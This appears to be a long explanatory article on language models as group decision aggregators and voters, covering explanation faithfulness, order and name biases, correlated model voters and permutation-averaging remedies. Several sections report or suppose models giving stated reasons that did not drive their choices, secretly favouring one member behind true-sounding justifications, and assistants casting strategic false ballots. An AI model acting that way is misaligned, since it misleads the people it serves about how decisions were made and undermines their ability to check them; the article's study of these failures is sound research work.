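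A model's choice can also match its stated reason by coincidence, since a model that only looks for the highest single rating may still pick the additive winner. The best test profiles are therefore ones on which the rules disagree, such as Du's conflicting profiles. The tester should also take the pick and the explanation from the same reply, because both can vary between identical runs, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026).

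In the one profile that Du prints, the models' stated reasons match their choices. The two models that picked C cited the combined ratings, and Claude Sonnet 5, which picked D, cited the lowest rating. Du doesn't report how often reasons and choices matched across the 3,600 replies in which a model chose its own method for a conflicting profile.

### Lists near the additive rule, explanations about averages

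In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi4. They generated 1,500 groups of four people, who each rated 25, 50 or 75 items from 0 to 100, so each prompt held 100, 200 or 300 ratings. The prompt asked the model to return its top ten items and explain its procedure to someone who knew nothing about recommender systems, but it didn't specify a rule for combining the ratings.

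The researchers scored how closely each list matched the top ten under each of four rules, with 1 for a perfect match. With 25 items, Llama scored 0.92 against the additive rule and 0.82 against least misery, while a random list scored 0.67 against either. Overall, the lists from Llama, Mistral and Phi4 came closest to the additive rule. The explanations mostly described averaging, which appeared in 94 to 99 percent of Phi4's explanations, 74 to 84 percent of Gemma's and 67 to 86 percent of Mistral's.

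Waterschoot and co-authors present this as a mismatch because averaging resembles the additive rule but isn't identical to it. They also note that every member rated every item, and in that case the sum and the average produce the same list. The real mismatch is between the stated average and Gemma's lists, which were closer to the "most pleasure" rule, which ranks items by their highest single rating, than to the additive rule with 25 items (0.95 against 0.91) and with 50 (0.84 against 0.82). Random averaging errors wouldn't normally have that effect, so Gemma probably gave extra weight to high single ratings and left this out of its explanations.

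The researchers scored the lists and sorted the explanations separately, so their results don't show how often an individual explanation contradicted its own list. The models may also have simplified their explanations because they were asked for simple ones.

Many explanations also cited criteria beyond the ratings, and some of these criteria became more common as the prompts grew. The researchers labeled the explanations with a keyword program, which could give one explanation several labels. On a sample of 100, the program agreed fairly well with the researchers' own labels.

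| Share of explanations (%) | 100 ratings | 200 ratings | 300 ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama: averaging | 21 | 41 | 74 |
| Llama: similarity between members | 26 | 43 | 75 |
| Llama: undefined popularity | 76 | 56 | 23 |
| Mistral: diversity of the list | 11 | 36 | 64 |
| Phi4: diversity of the list | 28 | 30 | 46 |
| Gemma: diversity of the list | 27 | 23 | 26 |

Llama's explanations became more specific with more ratings, but they also cited similarity between members three times as often. Claims that a list was diverse are odd because the items had only numbers, with no titles or genres, so a model could judge diversity only from the ratings.

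Waterschoot and co-authors suggest that the models actually combined several criteria, which could partly explain why their lists matched the additive rule less well as the number of items grew. Phi4's results give this only weak support, because its explanations changed much more than its lists did. Random lists also match less well when there are more items, so it is fairer to measure how much of the gap between a random score and a perfect one a model closes. Phi4 closed 73 percent of that gap with 25 items and 68 percent with 75, while its claims of diversity rose from 28 to 46 percent. Some of the decline is probably due to miscalculation, since small models also made more mistakes on large groups when researchers told them which rule to apply.

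### When the sum and the average disagree

A sum and an average can rank options differently when someone leaves a rating out. Suppose two friends both rate restaurant X at 5, and only one has been to restaurant Y, which she rates at 9. X has the higher sum, 10 to 9, but Y has the higher average, 9 to 5.

In general, let X have m ratings with average x, and let Y have k ratings with average y. The sum favours X while the average favours Y whenever

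1 < y/x < m/k.

Here y/x is 1.8 and m/k is 2. If both restaurants have the same number of ratings, m/k is 1 and the two methods can't disagree.

Adding up the ratings treats the missing one as a zero, while averaging treats it as equal to the average of Y's other ratings. Neither assumption is safe, because the friend who hasn't been to Y might love it or might have avoided it on purpose. A model that picks X and says that X has the highest average has given a false reason, and a tester who uses only complete ballots would never notice.

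### What drives an answer and what the explanation mentions

Research on models as judges shows that irrelevant details can decide a verdict without appearing in the explanation. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to pick the better of two texts and briefly explain why. They labeled the texts with invented details, such as whether the author was educated, and then swapped the labels.

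Claude 3 Haiku judged 100 pairs of short stories twice, with the "educated" label on a different author each time. It chose the first story 65 percentage points more often when the first author had the label, so its choice must have changed in at least 65 pairs, but only 3 of its 200 explanations mentioned education. *The Silent Judge* (2025) likewise reports that labels for a text's source and date shifted verdicts but never appeared in the justifications.

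A model's explanation can also mention something that had little effect on its choice. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its explanations, although swapping the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. Gender labels had little effect on any of the six models, unlike in the disputes described earlier. These models are now old. The labels also described the options' authors, not voters, so the results are indirect evidence about anonymity.

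Newer models' explanations do contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure is the share of the predictors' mistakes that the explanation removed:

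(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, for example, it has removed 30 percent of the mistakes. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent on this measure. A model's own explanation also helped slightly more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, so it probably contains some information about how that particular model decides.

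But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Explanations were least useful on these dilemmas, where they removed 6 percent of the predictors' mistakes.

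When models predicted someone's income, their explanations were misleading more often when the person's education or occupation changed between the two questions, but not when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the factors most relevant to the task. Misleading explanations therefore don't show that models usually hide bias behind principles.

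A tester can ask a group aggregator for a prediction of this kind. The model might say that R would have won if Carla and Dario had rated it 8 instead of 4. Under the additive rule this is correct, because R would then have 38 points to B's 36. The tester then changes the ratings, reruns the prompt and checks whether R wins. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), where models proposed changes to their own inputs, larger models were better at finding changes that altered their answers, with a gain of 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among proprietary models, so a bigger model may not help beyond a certain point.

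The same approach works for complaints about a rejected option. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models answer factual questions by choosing among candidates with short profiles, then say what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In about 32 percent of specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact the model said was missing. When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one set of three models, adding the fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second set showed no clear effect. If a model says it rejected R because "Dario can't eat there", the group should first check whether Dario said so.

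Reading the model's intermediate reasoning is only a partial substitute for these tests. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the bias in five models' reasoning steps with the bias in their answers and found correlations below 0.6 in most cases. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), fine-tuning made models much better at predicting which factors influenced them, but they still struggled to mention those factors when asked to explain a decision. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) found that requiring a judge to give its proof before its preference made its rankings and explanations less sensitive to irrelevant labels.

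### How a true reason can hide a favourite

A model can favour one member of a group and still give a true reason every time. Suppose it secretly gives Ana's ratings the same triple weight that the friends openly agreed to for her birthday. R then beats B by 48 to 42, as before. The model recommends R and explains that no one rates it below 4. That is true, and R is the least-misery winner. If Ana and Carla then exchange ballots, Ana's triple weight makes B win by 56 to 38, and the model explains that B has the highest total rating. That is also true, since the unweighted totals are still 36 for B and 30 for R.

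Both explanations are consistent with the ballots, and both name a rule that treats everyone equally. But the model followed Ana's ballot both times, which violates anonymity. Exchanging the ballots reveals this because neither rule's winner depends on who cast which ballot, so a model that really used least misery the first time would have picked R again.

If the model states a rule it didn't use, arguing about that rule may change its explanations without changing its choices. Dario might persuade the others that adding up ratings is fairer than least misery, and the model might agree and cite totals from then on. At the next dinner, it could still give Ana's ratings extra weight and follow her preference when the totals are close.

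### Does it matter if the reason didn't cause the choice?

One reply is that the friends need a justification for the choice, not an account of how the model made it. If R is the least-misery winner, they can verify that from the ballots and decide whether they accept it as a reason, however the model arrived at R. People also often justify a decision with reasons other than the ones that led them to it.

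The reply works well if the group names the rule before the model chooses, because there is then one correct answer (or a tie) and anyone with the ballots can spot a wrong one. It works much less well if the model names the rule afterwards. With the friends' ratings, the model could give a true reason for choosing either R or B, so the check rules out only G. That leaves the model enough freedom to favour Ana.

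Members may also not be good at checking. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, ran a randomized trial with 271 people, who saw five group members' ratings of ten restaurants and a recommendation. Some also saw an accurate one-sentence explanation of the rule the system used, with or without a chart. Participants then had to predict recommendations, say what would change them and spot wrong ones. Neither kind of explanation improved scores. A short program can do this check more reliably than people.

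Checking also requires the ballots, which members may prefer to keep private. Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* that hiding individual preferences protects privacy but can make an explanation less clear. For the additive and least-misery rules, an anonymous list of everyone's ratings is enough to verify the winner, but in a group of five friends, people could probably guess whose ratings are whose.

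## What happens when the models are the voters?

Models can also cast ballots that an ordinary voting rule then counts. A company might have eleven copies of one model vote on two designs, or each of the five friends might have an assistant that votes for them. The rule may satisfy an axiom while the whole system violates it, as in the earlier example of approval voting, where the menu order changed the ballots.

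### Eleven copies with the same bias

Suppose eleven copies of one model choose between R and B. Each copy answers separately and picks the first-listed option with probability 0.6. The probability that at least six of them pick it is

Σ C(11, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 11, or about 0.75.

If each copy of a model has a 60 percent chance of choosing whichever of two options is listed first, a majority vote among 11 independent copies picks the first-listed option about 75 percent of the time. With 101 copies, it does so about 98 percent of the time. The bias comes from the models' votes, since majority rule satisfies all four of May's axioms when there are two options. The system as a whole violates neutrality because reversing the order of the options would change which one is favored.

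Unanimity can also fail when models vote on people's behalf. Suppose five friends all prefer B to R, and each friend's assistant mistakenly votes for R 20 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, R wins a majority in about 6 percent of elections. If the assistants are copies of one model and all misread the menu in the same way, R wins 20 percent of the time.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. If φ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, k voters are worth about

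k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items and its best member on 71.8 percent. On three datasets the panel was worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes, while the corresponding figures for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model taking part in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

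Those tasks have right answers, so they are indirect evidence about preferences. If five friends all want B, their five assistants should all vote for B. Correlated ballots are a defect only when the agreement comes from the models rather than from the people they represent.

### Model voters and 180 students

In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) compared model voters with people in participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. In an earlier experiment, 180 university students voted on 24 projects for Zurich, with 60,000 Swiss francs to spend. Yang and colleagues gave the same list to 180 copies of GPT-4 and 180 of LLaMA-2, both long superseded.

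They also tried adding a persona to each prompt, a short description of one student's district and interests based on that student's survey answers. In the table, Kendall's correlation compares two rankings of the projects, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. Ballot overlap is the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on at least one.

| | Students | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2 |
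| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between results under different ballot types | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Correlation with the students' result, no persona | | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| The same, with persona | | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Overlap with a student's ballot, no persona | | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| The same, with persona | | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The four ballot types were approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, ranking five, and dividing ten points among projects. Switching ballot types changed the models' collective ranking more than the students'. On the point ballot, LLaMA-2 often assigned more than ten points in total.

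The overlap figures are low. Two ballots that each pick five of 24 projects at random overlap by about 0.13 on average, so LLaMA-2 without personas did little better than chance. Personas helped, but GPT-4 followed them too closely. The students gave about half their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and GPT-4 gave a larger share.

List order mattered for these voters, as it does for models that act as judges. Reversing the list changed LLaMA-2's collective ranking so much that its correlation fell to −0.2. GPT-4 was less affected by a reversed list, but when the researchers reversed only the projects' ID numbers, some of its lowest-ranked projects rose to the top. Noise probably doesn't explain these changes, because the collective rankings at temperature 1 correlated above 0.8 with those at 0.5 and 1.5. Yang and colleagues found no general preference for the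 top of the list. They had no reordered ballots from the students, so the experiment can't show whether order would have affected people less.

Without personas, the 180 copies all received the same prompt and differed only through random sampling. At temperature 1, two GPT-4 ballots had an average overlap of 0.56, or roughly three and a half shared projects out of five. Raising the temperature to 1.5 cut the overlap to 0.33 but barely changed the correlation with the students' result, from 0.39 to 0.37. The added variation was random and didn't reflect the preferences of different voters. When students could approve as many projects as they liked, they chose anywhere from 2 to all 24, while GPT-4's choices clustered around five.

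### Ballots for people who don't vote

If a model can imitate a voter, it could vote on behalf of people who stay away. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, tested this in 363 simulated elections, and the journal EPJ Data Science published the study in February 2026. They used three sources of human choices:

- the United States presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, with 17,010 survey respondents
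- a survey in the Swiss city of Aarau, where 3,314 residents chose among five invented projects
- Aarau's real participatory budgeting vote of 2023, with 33 projects and 505 voters whose survey answers the researchers could use

Each prompt described one person's background, politics and, in Aarau, favourite kinds of project. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, filled in the ballots, though not every model was used in every setting.

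The models' ballots matched people's choices 84.5 percent of the time in the two-candidate elections, 28.0 percent with five projects and 5.7 percent with 33. The score counts how many of a person's preferences for one project over another also appear in the model's ballot. If the score is simply the share that appear, random ballots supporting two of five projects would average 30 percent, and random ballots supporting three of 33 would average about 9 percent. So the models may have done no better than chance on the Aarau projects.

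The winners matched much better than the ballots, by a margin that depended on the counting rule. Utilitarian greedy funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out. The method of equal shares splits the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100. Six of them support a park that costs 60 and a square that costs 40, and the other four support a playground that costs 40. Greedy funds the park and the square, so the four get nothing they voted for. Under equal shares, each voter has 10 to spend, so the six fund the park with their 60 and the four fund the playground with their 40.

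Across the Aarau elections, the winners under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, which is also proportional, matched the human result 69.9 percent on average. The paper reports this as 31.6 percent higher than greedy, which puts greedy at 38 percent if the difference is in percentage points or 53 percent if it is relative. Part of the gap arises because equal shares funds more projects, but it remained 22.8 percent higher when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

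Majumdar and colleagues attribute this to cheap projects, which need few supporters and so win under many different sets of ballots. When 80 percent of voters abstained, equal shares still funded 84 percent of the same projects. This makes the rule resilient to bad ballots, but an outcome that changes little when most voters abstain also depends only weakly on what those voters want. Agreement with the human outcome is therefore poor evidence that the models represented anyone well.

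The researchers then removed people who resembled likely abstainers because of low engagement, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions, and gave some of them model stand-ins. They measured how much of the lost agreement with the full result came back:

(agreement with stand-ins − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without).

If abstention lowers agreement from 100 to 60 percent and model stand-ins raise it to 80, the stand-ins have recovered half the loss. When models stood in for 94 of 126 voters with low engagement, the method of equal shares recovered up to 50 percent more than it did for randomly chosen absentees. The advantage was 40 percent for people with weak digital skills and 25 percent for those who distrust institutions. On average, proportional rules recovered 7.5 percent more than the greedy rule.

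All these "abstainers" had voted, which is how the researchers knew their choices. People who complete two surveys and a ballot may differ a lot from people who do none of that. Majumdar and colleagues say they don't advocate replacing voters who choose to abstain.

The models were also less accurate for people who favoured projects for the elderly, and in the American elections being white predicted a mismatch. If a model misrepresents some groups more often than others, exchanging two people's views can change the result, so the whole system violates anonymity even if the counting rule treats all ballots alike. Other simulations also get a group's overall opinion wrong. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), the share of simulated panel members who wanted to resume a construction project ranged from 29 to 89 percent, depending on the model, against 57 percent in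 the real panel.

The study also supports the finding that models are sensitive to ballot type. Models' choices agreed across types 71 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people. The human figure is inflated because, for the real Aarau vote, the researchers derived the simpler ballots from the ones on which people had divided points. The paper calls such disagreement between ballots intransitivity, but it doesn't involve preference cycles.

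### Copies that all vote strategically

An assistant could also submit a false ballot to help the person it represents. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when three or more options can each win, every voting rule that always picks a single winner without using chance either is a dictatorship or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences.

Copies of one model might all vote strategically in the same way. Suppose three people rank the restaurants R, B, G, three rank them B, R, G, and one ranks them G, R, B. Under the Borda rule, R wins with 10 points to 9 for B and 2 for G. If the assistants of the R and B supporters all rank the rival restaurant last, G gets 8 points, R 7 and B 6, so the group goes to the restaurant that six of the seven people like least.

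How often language models would vote strategically is unknown. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* provides a test with 600 elections under five rules. For each election, a program tries every possible ballot and finds those that would help the voter. The paper reports how the scoring works on reference strategies but gives no results for language models.

### One decider, a vote or a discussion

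Multi-agent systems, in which several models work on a task together, also need a way to reach one decision. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) reviewed 52 such systems in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* and found that most either let one designated model decide or used plurality voting. Letting one model decide violates the non-dictatorship axiom. Copies of a program have no claim to equal treatment, but relying on one model has a practical drawback, since the whole system fails when that model does.

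Zhao and colleagues also had ten copies of a model rank the possible answers to exam questions and combined the rankings with different rules. On one large set of questions, a single GPT-4 ballot was right 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for plurality and 81.9 percent for each of the five other ranking rules. For a Qwen model with 110 billion parameters, voting changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. When copies mostly agree, most rules pick the same answer, so replacing plurality with a rule that satisfies more axioms changes little.

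Letting one model read the ballots and decide was riskier. GPT-4 was right 82.1 percent of the time with real ballots in its prompt, but only 70.9 percent with random ballots. The accuracy of another Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, fell from 69.7 to 39.5 percent.

Later systems often let the models discuss before they decide. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that requiring consensus generally worked better for models with 30 billion or more parameters, while voting worked better for models with about 8 billion, which tended to adopt the first or dominant argument. Details of the procedure can reintroduce unequal treatment of the models. In the debate system tested in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), the first model's answer stands if the models haven't settled on one by the last round of voting.

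Interaction between copies of a model can also create biases that no single copy shows. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) studied this with a naming game. Two randomly paired copies of a model each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each copy remembers only its last five meetings, and the prompt doesn't mention the group, yet the groups nearly always settled on one word.

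To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to run the game. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on eleven pairs of words. Some groups magnified a preference that single copies already had, while others developed one even though single copies were neutral. Single copies of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

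Larger groups were more predictable. Groups of GPT-4o copies deciding between "White" and "African" chose "African" in 63 percent of runs at the smallest of four group sizes and in every run at the largest. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

When separate copies of a model vote between two options, the majority magnifies any lean the copies share. An option that each copy picks 40 percent of the time usually loses, but if each copy is equally likely to choose either option, so is the majority. In the naming game, by contrast, a copy's choice depends on the other copies' earlier choices, so its answer to a first prompt doesn't predict where the group will end up. Flint and colleagues rewarded copies for matching each other, not for satisfying anyone's preferences, and each group contained only one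 model, so their results don't show how a mixed group would vote on a restaurant. They do give a reason to collect every ballot before any model sees another's, which keeps the models from influencing each other but doesn't remove the bias each one starts with.

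## Can hiding names and averaging over orders restore equal treatment?

When ballots are rankings or ratings, changes to the prompt can make a model treat all voters exactly alike and all options exactly alike, though it can still choose badly. These changes help less with free text, because the way people write can reveal who they are. For the five friends, this takes between one and 720 prompts.

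### Neutral labels

The simplest remedy is to replace "Ana" and "Bob" with "Voter 1" and "Voter 2". This removes the effect of anything the model associates with the names, including the lean towards women in the studies of disputes. A group of five men and a group of five women who submit the same rankings then produce the same prompt, so neutral labels also handle replacing voters with different people who have the same rankings, which anonymity doesn't cover.

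Replacing names with labels like "Voter 1" doesn't deal with order, since Voter 1 still comes first. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) both hides identities and randomizes order in a prompt for models that debate each other. The ordinary prompt marks one answer as the model's own. The anonymized prompt labels that answer and another model's "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", in random order.

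Hiding names can also remove information that matters. If the prompt lists a peanut allergy beside Eve's name, the allergy has to be added to her ballot before her name is removed.

### Sorting and tallies

With the names gone, a program can sort the ballots alphabetically. If Ana and Carla exchange ballots, the sorted list does not change, so the model receives the same prompt and anonymity holds exactly.

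But sorting can break neutrality, because the order depends on the options' labels. For the five friends, the three ballots that read B, R, G come before the two that read R, G, B. Suppose the model always picks the first choice on the first ballot, which is B. If R and B trade labels, the two ballots become B, G, R and the three become R, B, G. The two now come first, so the model picks B again, but neutrality requires it to pick R. Without sorting, the same model would always pick Ana's first choice, which satisfies neutrality but violates anonymity.

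Sorting free-text messages alphabetically also preserves anonymity, but a friend who notices could start every message with "Aardvark" to be listed first.

A tally goes a step further and drops the list:

- 3 ballots: B, R, G
- 2 ballots: R, G, B

Two profiles have the same tally exactly when one is a rearrangement of the other. An aggregator given only the tally is therefore anonymous, and the tally contains everything an anonymous rule could use. Shorter summaries lose information. For example, a table of head-to-head votes is enough to find the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, but not the plurality winner. The tally can also include agreed weights, as when Ana's triple birthday vote changes the counts to 3 and 4.

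The rows of the tally still need an order, and alphabetical order causes the same neutrality problem as before. Putting the most common ballot first avoids the problem here, but not when two different ballots are equally common. If all the ballots differ, as free-text ballots nearly always do, the tally just lists each ballot once.

### Averaging over every order

Permutation averaging takes the most computation of the remedies. It runs the model on every reordering of the ballots and every relabeling of the options, converts the answers back to the original labels and averages them.

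Let p(x | P) be the probability that the model names x when the prompt contains profile P. A reordering π changes which ballot is in which place, and a relabeling σ gives option x the label σ(x). If σ exchanges R and B and the model answers "B", that counts towards R. With n voters and m options, the averaged probability is

q(x | P) = 1/(n! m!) · Σ_π Σ_σ p(σ(x) | σπP).

To prove anonymity, exchange the ballots in any way ρ. Then q(x | ρP) averages the terms p(σ(x) | σπρP). As π runs through all n! reorderings, πρ also runs through each of them exactly once, so the sum contains the same terms in a different sequence and

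q(x | ρP) = q(x | P).

Neutrality follows in the same way. After a renaming τ, the average for the renamed option consists of the terms p(στ(x) | στπP), because it makes no difference whether the relabeling or the reordering comes first. As σ runs through all m! relabelings, so does στ, which gives

q(τ(x) | τP) = q(x | P).

The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds however biased the model is. A model that always follows the first ballot now chooses R with probability 40 percent and B with 60 percent, as if it drew a voter at random. A model that answers "B" whatever the ballots contain now chooses each restaurant a third of the time. Both treat everyone equally, but the second sends the friends to G a third of the time, although they all prefer R to G.

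Relabeling also controls for menu order if the prompt always prints the labels in the same order, because each restaurant then moves to a different line when its label changes.

For the five friends, the full average takes 5! × 3! = 720 prompts. Hiding the names makes many of them identical. The friends submit only two kinds of ballot, which have 10 distinct orders, so 60 different prompts are enough. A tally already guarantees anonymity, so it takes only six prompts, one for each relabeling of the options. This is the best method for rankings, at least with few options, since five options need 120 relabelings and seven need 5,040. Free text has no useful tally, so five written ballots need all 720 prompts, and six need 4,320.

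### Sampling the orders

A group can instead draw some of the orders at random and count the answers. With 48 draws, the standard error of an estimated probability is

√(q(1 − q)/48),

which is largest at q = ½, where it is about 7 percentage points. That is a lot if the race is close. Suppose the full average gives R 55 percent and B 45 percent. The most frequent answer in 48 draws will then be B about a quarter of the time, if a coin settles ties.

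These errors don't favour anyone. Given a single prompt with freshly shuffled ballots and randomly assigned labels, the model names x with probability exactly q(x | P), so one shuffle gives the same lottery as all 720 prompts. More prompts only make the result steadier from run to run.

This requires a new random draw for each decision. A fixed set of 48 orders, reused for every dinner, could put some ballots near the top more often than others. The friends should also agree on the number of draws beforehand, or Bob could keep rerunning the prompt until he gets R.

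### What averaging leaves broken

Averaging doesn't change how often the model makes a bad choice. If it picks the Pareto-dominated G in 4 percent of prompts across all orders, then q(G | P) is 4 percent. Taking the most frequent answer would remove these rare Pareto violations, but if G were the most frequent answer, G would be chosen every time.

The most frequent answer can also violate monotonicity, even if no option loses probability when it gains support. Suppose a voter moves R above G and the averaged probabilities change like this:

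| | R | B | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0 |

R has become more likely, as it should. But nearly all of G's probability has gone to B, so the most frequent answer changes from R to B. Drawing the restaurant at random from the averaged probabilities would avoid this violation but would make the choice less predictable. The violation can't happen with two options, because any probability that R gains comes from B.

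*From Debate to Decision* proves that an equal-weight average of several models' probabilities is anonymous, neutral, unanimous and monotone. The voters in this proof are the models themselves, so the average still favours the ballot listed first if every model does. The monotonicity result also applies to the averaged probabilities, not the most frequent answer.

Hiding names and averaging over orders do not break exact ties. In Ana and Bob's symmetric deadlock over R and B, the two proofs together imply q(R | P) = q(B | P) = ½, so they still need a lottery. Ties can also occur without such symmetry, for example if the model happened to favour R and B equally for the five friends. For these ties, Xia proposes a fixed tie-breaking method that keeps anonymity and neutrality wherever a single winner can satisfy both, and an efficient algorithm to compute it for full rankings.

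### Neural networks with the symmetries built in

A system designed with these symmetries needs less averaging. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) tested this on small neural networks that read rankings and return one or more winners. These networks are not language models, but the results show how the remedies affect whether a system satisfies other axioms.

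Hornischer and Terzopoulou first trained networks to imitate known voting rules. One network reproduced the exact plurality result on about 95 percent of profiles but satisfied neutrality on only about 80 percent. The neutrality test was strict, since a profile failed if any of 50 random relabelings changed the result. Adding relabeled copies of the training profiles didn't reliably help.

They then trained networks directly on the axioms, using random profiles of up to 55 voters and five options. One design turns each ballot into a list of numbers and averages the lists, so the order of the ballots can't matter and anonymity is exact, as with a tally. They added neutrality by averaging the network's outputs over all relabelings of the options, at most 120. The table shows the percentage of profiles on which each rule or network satisfied an axiom. Stable Voting is a recent rule that always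 elects the Condorcet winner if there is one.

| | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 28.5 |
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 37.2 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 |
| Ballot-averaging network | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 41.8 |
| The same, all relabelings | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 41.2 |
| Standard network | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 39.5 |
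| The same, all relabelings | 89.2 | 100 | 95.0 | 42.2 |
| The same, sampled orders | 89.8 | 86.8 | 95.5 | 36.5 |

All of them satisfied Pareto efficiency on every profile tested. The ballot-averaging network with all relabelings did about as well as Borda. It led by 1.3 points on the Condorcet axiom and 4 on independence, but each score comes from only 400 profiles, so both leads are within sampling error. This result shows that a system can have both symmetries without doing worse on the other axioms.

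The last two rows suggest that full relabeling is a better use of a limited number of runs than sampling. The sampled version used 12 relabelings with 10 ballot orders each, for a total of 120 runs, which is the most that full relabeling needs. Full relabeling achieved perfect neutrality and nearly the same anonymity, while sampling left both imperfect. Sampling also seemed to hurt independence, which was 5.7 points lower than with full relabeling, and 6 points lower in a third type of network. Either gap alone could be chance, but it is less likely that both are.

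*Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) removes the need for averaging by using networks that represent voters and options as points in a graph. A graph has no first or last entry, so the networks treat all voters equally and all options equally by construction. A language model reads its prompt as a sequence, so it needs tallies, shuffling or averaging to get the same guarantee.

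### Tests on language models

Tests of permutation methods on language models in 2025 and 2026 mostly reordered the answer options in exam questions. None appears to have averaged over the order of voters' ballots, so the evidence is indirect.

Khan, L and Misri (*Bits or permutations?*, 2026) gave two small Qwen models 1,200 questions in eight orders: the four rotations of the original order and the four rotations of its reverse. Two single orders, one from each set, led to different answers on 42 percent of questions for the smaller model and 28 percent for the larger. When the four orders within each set were averaged, the two averages still gave different answers on 19 and 15 percent of questions.

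The remaining disagreement is expected, because averaging over rotations removes the effect of rotating the list but not of reversing it. For three restaurants, the rotations R, G, B, then G, B, R, then B, R, G never put B directly before G, so a model sensitive to which restaurant comes next could still favour one. Only averaging over all six orders gives exact neutrality. *Hearing the Order* (2025) found the same pattern in models that answer questions about audio. A majority vote over rotations helped, and one over all orders helped more.

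The first extra order brings most of the benefit. Using two orders raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy by 3.5 points, and using four raised it by 5.3. Many chatbots don't reveal their probabilities, so their users can only count answers. Khan and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between counting answers and averaging probabilities, although counting left slightly more disagreement in a heavily compressed version of the smaller model.

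Ok and colleagues tested a method that takes less compute, combining each order with its reverse, on 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. The number of questions on which order changed the answer fell by about a third. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions that got the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. Choosing a restaurant for dinner has no objectively correct answer, but a model that chose the dominated restaurant G in every order would also have a flip rate of zero. Reversing a list of three restaurants also leaves the second one in place, so the method doesn't remove a bias towards the middle position.

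Another method that takes little computation estimates the model's bias toward each letter, using about 5 percent of the questions, and divides that bias out of the model's probabilities. In the same tests, moving the correct answer from letter to letter changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average. The correction reduced this change to 9.6 points and reversal reduced it to 8.2, but only reversal made answers change less often. Using both reduced the change in accuracy to about 5 points.

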